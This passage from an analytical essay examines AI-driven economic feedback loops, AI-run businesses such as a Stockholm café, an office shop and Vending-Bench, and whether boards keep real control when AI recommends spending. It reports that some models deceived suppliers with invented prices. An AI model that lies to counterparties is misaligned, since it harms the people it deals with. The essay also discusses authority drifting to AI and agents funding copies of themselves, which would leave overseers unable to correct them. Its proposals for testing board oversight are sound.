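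Epoch AI did find an earlier acceleration, around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. It roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. Claude Code did not yet exist, and AI companies were earning far less than they do now, so new training methods are a more likely cause than either loop.

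Anthropic also saw a bend in its own version of the index, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks. The rate of improvement leading up to Mythos Preview was 1.9 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where Anthropic placed the break. After interviewing the people involved, it concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without much help from AI. Outsiders can't easily check this conclusion because the details are confidential.

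Delays are one reason the index might not have accelerated yet. Much of the extra revenue from 2026 will pay for chips that start running only in 2027 or 2028. AI's help with research also takes time to appear in the scores. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's score reflects the help its developers got from earlier models, and that its own contribution will show up only in the scores of later models. But delays can't explain everything, because suppliers and investors often paid for compute before the revenue arrived.

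The elasticities may also be too high. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At those rates, with an elasticity of 6.5, the index should have risen by 16 to 18 points a year, but it rose by 14. An elasticity of about 5.4 would match the actual rise. It would also lower the totals for the four cases by about a sixth, to 1.8, 1.12, 0.89 and 0.56, leaving only the first two above 1.

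The same check counts against the estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With an elasticity of 6.5, tenfold growth would raise the index by about 24 or 25 points a year, far more than it has actually risen. The score of 1.18 without counting money is therefore hard to reconcile with the record.

Extra research compute may also help less than its share of spending suggests. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. If other research follows the same pattern, paying for more AI researchers would add less than it does in the formula.

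Finally, some of the revenue growth probably does not come from better models. A bank that tests an AI system in 2025 and deploys it company-wide in 2026 pays far more in the second year for the same capability. The AI Futures Project notes that its revenue relationship also leaves out other causes of growth, including the share of compute that laboratories use to serve customers. The last case in the table allows for this by attributing only half the growth to better AI, and its total is well below 1.

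Revenue from wider adoption pays for chips that improve the next model, but it acts like an outside input because it would have grown even if the models had stayed the same. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have also been doubling or tripling each year. Steady growth in inputs like these can keep the index rising at a steady rate even when the total is below 1, which fits the record since 2024 better than a total of 2.2 does. Progress could therefore slow once most of the customers who want today's AI have bought it.

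## Whether AI could take the financing decisions

The financing response in these totals depends on decisions by boards, investors and lenders. Some people exclude money from AI self-improvement because humans control it, but what they exclude would change if AI started making those decisions. Larkfield's forty fundraisers could hand their work to AI one task at a time without any change to Larkfield's research.

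AI could take part in a financial decision at four levels, each of which leaves people less to do:

| Level | What AI would do at Larkfield | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | Estimate how much customers will spend in 2028 | Decide how to respond |
| Preparing the case | Compare suppliers and draft a proposal for a $2 billion lease | Approve or reject the proposal |
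| Spending within a limit | Rent chips for up to $50 million a month | Set the limit and supply the money |
| Full authority | Raise $10 billion and sign a ten-year contract | Nothing, unless they take the authority back |

A company can go through these levels out of order. It can let an AI system spend money before the system can forecast well, which is roughly what happened at a café in Stockholm.

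### A café with almost nothing to eat

Andon Labs, a startup that tests whether AI agents can run businesses, opened the café in April 2026 and put an agent called Mona in charge. People make the coffee, while Mona hires them and orders supplies. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona ordered too much bread on some days and missed the ordering deadline on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. An Andon employee said Mona lost track of what it had already ordered because the model's working memory was limited.

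Andon later moved Mona to a newer model, but the café still had a forecasting problem in November. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), Mona stopped ordering fresh food altogether after unsold pastries went to waste in the summer. The only food left was a packaged chocolate ball, and customers who came in for lunch walked out.

Once the café stopped selling pastries, its sales records couldn't show how many people wanted one. Similarly, when a laboratory runs out of chips, its revenue reflects only the customers it could serve. Anyone who forecasts demand from that revenue, human or AI, could order too little compute for the next two years.

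The café is still weak evidence about how well AI could forecast for a laboratory, which has usage data from far more customers. The café's ordering mistakes are also cheap and apparent by closing time, while a laboratory that orders a data centre may wait two years to find out whether it bought too much. Even an excellent forecast wouldn't settle how much to order, because someone would still have to decide how much risk of bankruptcy to accept, as Amodei did when he considered a $1 trillion order.

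### Four hundred pounds of onions

Anthropic and Andon Labs began an earlier experiment in 2025, putting a version of Claude called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes the first phase, a month-long trial with Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius got newer models and better tools for researching prices, and weeks with a loss became rare. But it couldn't pay for anything online, so it prepared each purchase and a person had to approve it.

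Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, whose rules required its approval for all financial decisions. When an engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Seymour Cash drafted one for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. If the market price changed, one side would pay the other the difference. Both agents were ready to go ahead until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

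The proposal was clear and its arithmetic was correct, so a reviewer who checked only what was on the page would have approved it. The second agent didn't help because it ran on the same model as the first, and Anthropic notes that the two shared many blind spots. A laboratory's lawyers would presumably catch a mistake like this in a billion-dollar lease, and newer models might too. The onion case doesn't show how often AI would make a mistake in such a lease and lawyers and finance staff would also miss it.

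AI may already be choosing larger projects at some startups. In The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026), the investor Helena Gagern describes a founder whose company had no employees but had a drug in animal testing. AI agents had driven the choice of disease, the research and the trial design. This is a second-hand account of one company, and a drug that reaches animal testing can still be a bad investment.

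### Spending up to a limit

Several people have let agents spend real money on their own, in amounts that range from pocket change to the price of a house:

| What the agent was running | Money available | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One purchase in a staff marketplace | Under $5 | It bought 19 ping-pong balls |
| Vending kiosk in a newsroom | $1,000 | It bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and lost the money |
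| Café in Stockholm | $21,000 | It spent over $16,000 in about a month, against $5,700 of sales |
| Shop in San Francisco | $100,000 | It took about $20,000 in five months and made a loss |
| Construction of a biotech laboratory | About $500,000 | Work was under way in November 2026 |

The ping-pong ball example comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude traded goods on behalf of the company's staff. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French article about Andon's new platform for AI-run companies, reports a total of 186 deals worth about $4,000. Futurism reports on the kiosk, which stood in the Wall Street Journal's offices. The half-million-dollar budget is by far the largest, but The Irish Times got the figure from the founders, who have an interest in making their agent sound capable.

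The San Francisco shop is Andon Market, where an agent called Luna orders stock, sets prices and manages three employees. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that Luna set a price of $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, and that just over $60,000 of the budget remained after five months. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* puts the loss after four months at $62,000. One article may have reported the money left as the money lost, or the reverse, or the $62,000 may include the AI bill, which Andon pays.

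Andon's founders made the shop's largest financial commitment themselves. They signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, which totals $270,000, nearly three times what they gave Luna, the AI agent, to spend. They had therefore accepted most of the financial risk before Luna bought anything.

A simulation makes it easier to compare models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model gets $500 to start a simulated vending machine business, and its score is the money it has after a year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and set prices. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A model that fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row goes bankrupt.

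GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance in September 2026, at $15,515, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol reached $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached $9,235. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times the best AI result.

Some of the models got good prices by deceiving suppliers. Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda, then told another that it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price. Inventing revenue figures for a lender in the same way would be fraud. Deception doesn't seem necessary for a high score, though, because Andon found that Astra earned the most and did so without lying.

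Trading shares would also be a poor test of whether AI could finance a data centre. A model can usually sell $10,000 of shares within seconds, and its trades hardly affect the price. A laboratory can't get out of a ten-year contract for chips so easily, and its order may change what rivals pay and what investors think of the company. A model could therefore trade well for years without facing the hardest parts of a financing decision.

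Agents inside AI laboratories already decide how to use small amounts of compute. When a coding agent runs another test, it uses chips that somebody else could have used. OpenAI's researchers use agents so heavily that a person can hardly approve every step, but people there still make the much larger spending decisions, such as whether to scale up a system.

Raising money is a separate skill, and one of Andon's vending agents tried something close to it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how the agent offered customers credits at its happy-hour price, which Andon calls "effectively a loan with abysmal interest". For example, if a customer pays $5 today for credit that buys $10 worth of snacks next week, the agent has borrowed $5 and must repay twice as much in snacks. This is very far from persuading a bank to lend $10 billion, but both require the borrower to know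 how much the loan will cost.

### Can an agent pay for its own compute?

An agent that earns more than it spends on compute could use the surplus to rent more compute and run more copies of itself. This would be a small-scale version of the economic feedback loop, without anyone approving each purchase.

Andon's shop took in about $20,000 in five months and used about $20,000 worth of AI, so its revenue covered only Luna's computing bill, and Andon had to pay for the stock, staff and rent. The café may be doing worse. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the charges for running Mona match or exceed its revenue.

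The simulated vending machine easily covers the cost of its agent. A year of GPT-6 Sol costs $104, and the model made about $134 per dollar of compute. Astra costs $810 and made about $19 per dollar. One reason the result differs from the shop's is that the simulated business has no staff and pays $2 a day for its location, whereas the shop pays about $250 a day in rent. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that real vending machines had also become profitable by late 2025.

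Even a profitable vending machine provides very little finance. Anthropic would need about five million machines as profitable as GPT-6 Sol's to pay the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, and there wouldn't be enough customers for that many machines.

An agent might earn more by selling skilled work, such as software, but it would have to pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones. Inc. Russia, retelling a Wall Street Journal article, describes a test in which two Google models had to analyse a frame from a video. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 85 steps for about $1. The lighter Gemini 3 Flash failed after 952 steps, at a cost of $14.

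Somebody also has to check the work, because an agent often can't tell that it has failed. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average for each success. With c for the compute cost of an attempt and v for the cost of checking it,

cost of each success = (c + v) / p

As an invented example, suppose customers pay $100 for each hour a job would take a person. Each attempt by the agent costs $60 in compute and $120 in checking per eight hours of that time. The agent succeeds at half of its eight-hour jobs, and its chance of success halves with every additional eight hours.

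| Length of job | Payment | Chance of success | Compute per success | Checking per success | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $800 | 50% | $120 | $240 | $440 profit |
| 16 hours | $1,600 | 25% | $480 | $960 | $160 profit |
| 32 hours | $3,200 | 6.25% | $3,840 | $7,680 | $8,320 loss |

Payment rises in proportion to the length of the job, but the number of attempts needed rises much faster. The 32-hour job would lose $4,480 even if compute were free, so the agent needs to succeed more often. It would break even on that job if 22.5% of its attempts succeeded ($720 cost per attempt ÷ $3,200 payment). Its results might be better than those in the table if agents that get through the early part of a job are less likely to fail later.

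It could also split the job into four eight-hour pieces and have each one checked before starting the next. That would cut the total cost to $1,440 and leave a profit of $1,760. This works well for software, where automatic tests can do much of the checking, but badly for financing decisions, because nobody can test today whether a data centre will have enough customers in 2029.

### Who loses the money

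An AI system that chose data-centre contracts better than any finance chief might still not get the authority to sign them. Investors who put in $10 billion want somebody they can question, dismiss or sue if the money is lost. An AI system has no savings to lose, so the losses fall on people. In many countries, company law also requires at least one human director, and directors remain responsible for decisions they delegate.

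Andon's AI, Luna, runs a shop, but Andon would still owe the wages and the rent if Luna ruined the business. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that Andon formally employs everyone Luna hires and guarantees their pay. The company has had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law, according to etailment.

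Investors may care less about accountability if someone else promises to cover their losses. With a guarantee like Broadcom's in the Big Sky deal, a lender might not mind whether a person or an AI system chose the chips. People also put their savings into index funds, which pick shares by a fixed rule, although that rule is far easier to inspect than an AI model.

Authority could also pass to AI gradually. Larkfield's board might let an agent spend $50 million a month, then raise the limit to $500 million after a good year because monthly meetings were slowing the company down. The agent could then spend $6 billion a year without the board ever having voted to give up control of the company's finances. People would still have to raise any money that customers didn't provide.

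### A hundred approvals in a row

Suppose Larkfield's board keeps the final say over purchases, and over several years it approves all 100 that the company's AI system recommends. Some people would say the board has control in name only, because the result would have been the same if it had never met. Others would reply that the board could have refused at any time, and had no reason to refuse good recommendations.

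The board's power to refuse can also affect what the AI system proposes, even when the board doesn't use it. If the board once rejected a ten-year lease, the system might offer only five-year leases from then on, and the board might approve every one. A count of refusals would not show this influence, so the record should include proposals that the system changed or withdrew because of the board's questions.

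Refusals don't prove that control is effective either. Seymour Cash turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled under this boss, and Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of it.

The people who prompt an AI can also have more influence over a decision than the AI does. Luna, an AI, recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Andon's staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to News Anyway, the staff had first told Luna to look for its attendance policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Those instructions steered Luna towards recommending dismissal.

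A long run of approvals is weaker evidence than it seems that a board approves everything it receives. Suppose 4% of the system's recommendations are bad and a careful board would catch half of those, so it would refuse 2% overall. It would still have a 13% chance of approving 100 in a row (0.98 to the power of 100) and about a 2% chance of approving 200 in a row. But a laboratory might sign billion-dollar contracts only ten times a year, and a careful board would approve all ten about 82% of the time. It could take decades of approvals to distinguish a careful board from one that approves everything.

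Larkfield could get an answer sooner by slipping deliberately flawed proposals among the real ones, with someone ready to stop any that the board approved. Directors could also write down their own decisions before seeing the AI's advice. The record would then show how often they disagreed with the system, whether they changed their minds, and whether a refusal kept the money unspent or the same purchase went through a month later under another name. The board would have control in name only if it approved the flawed proposals as readily as the sound ones, but if it caught most of them, it could fairly claim to control the money, even in a year when it approved every real proposal.
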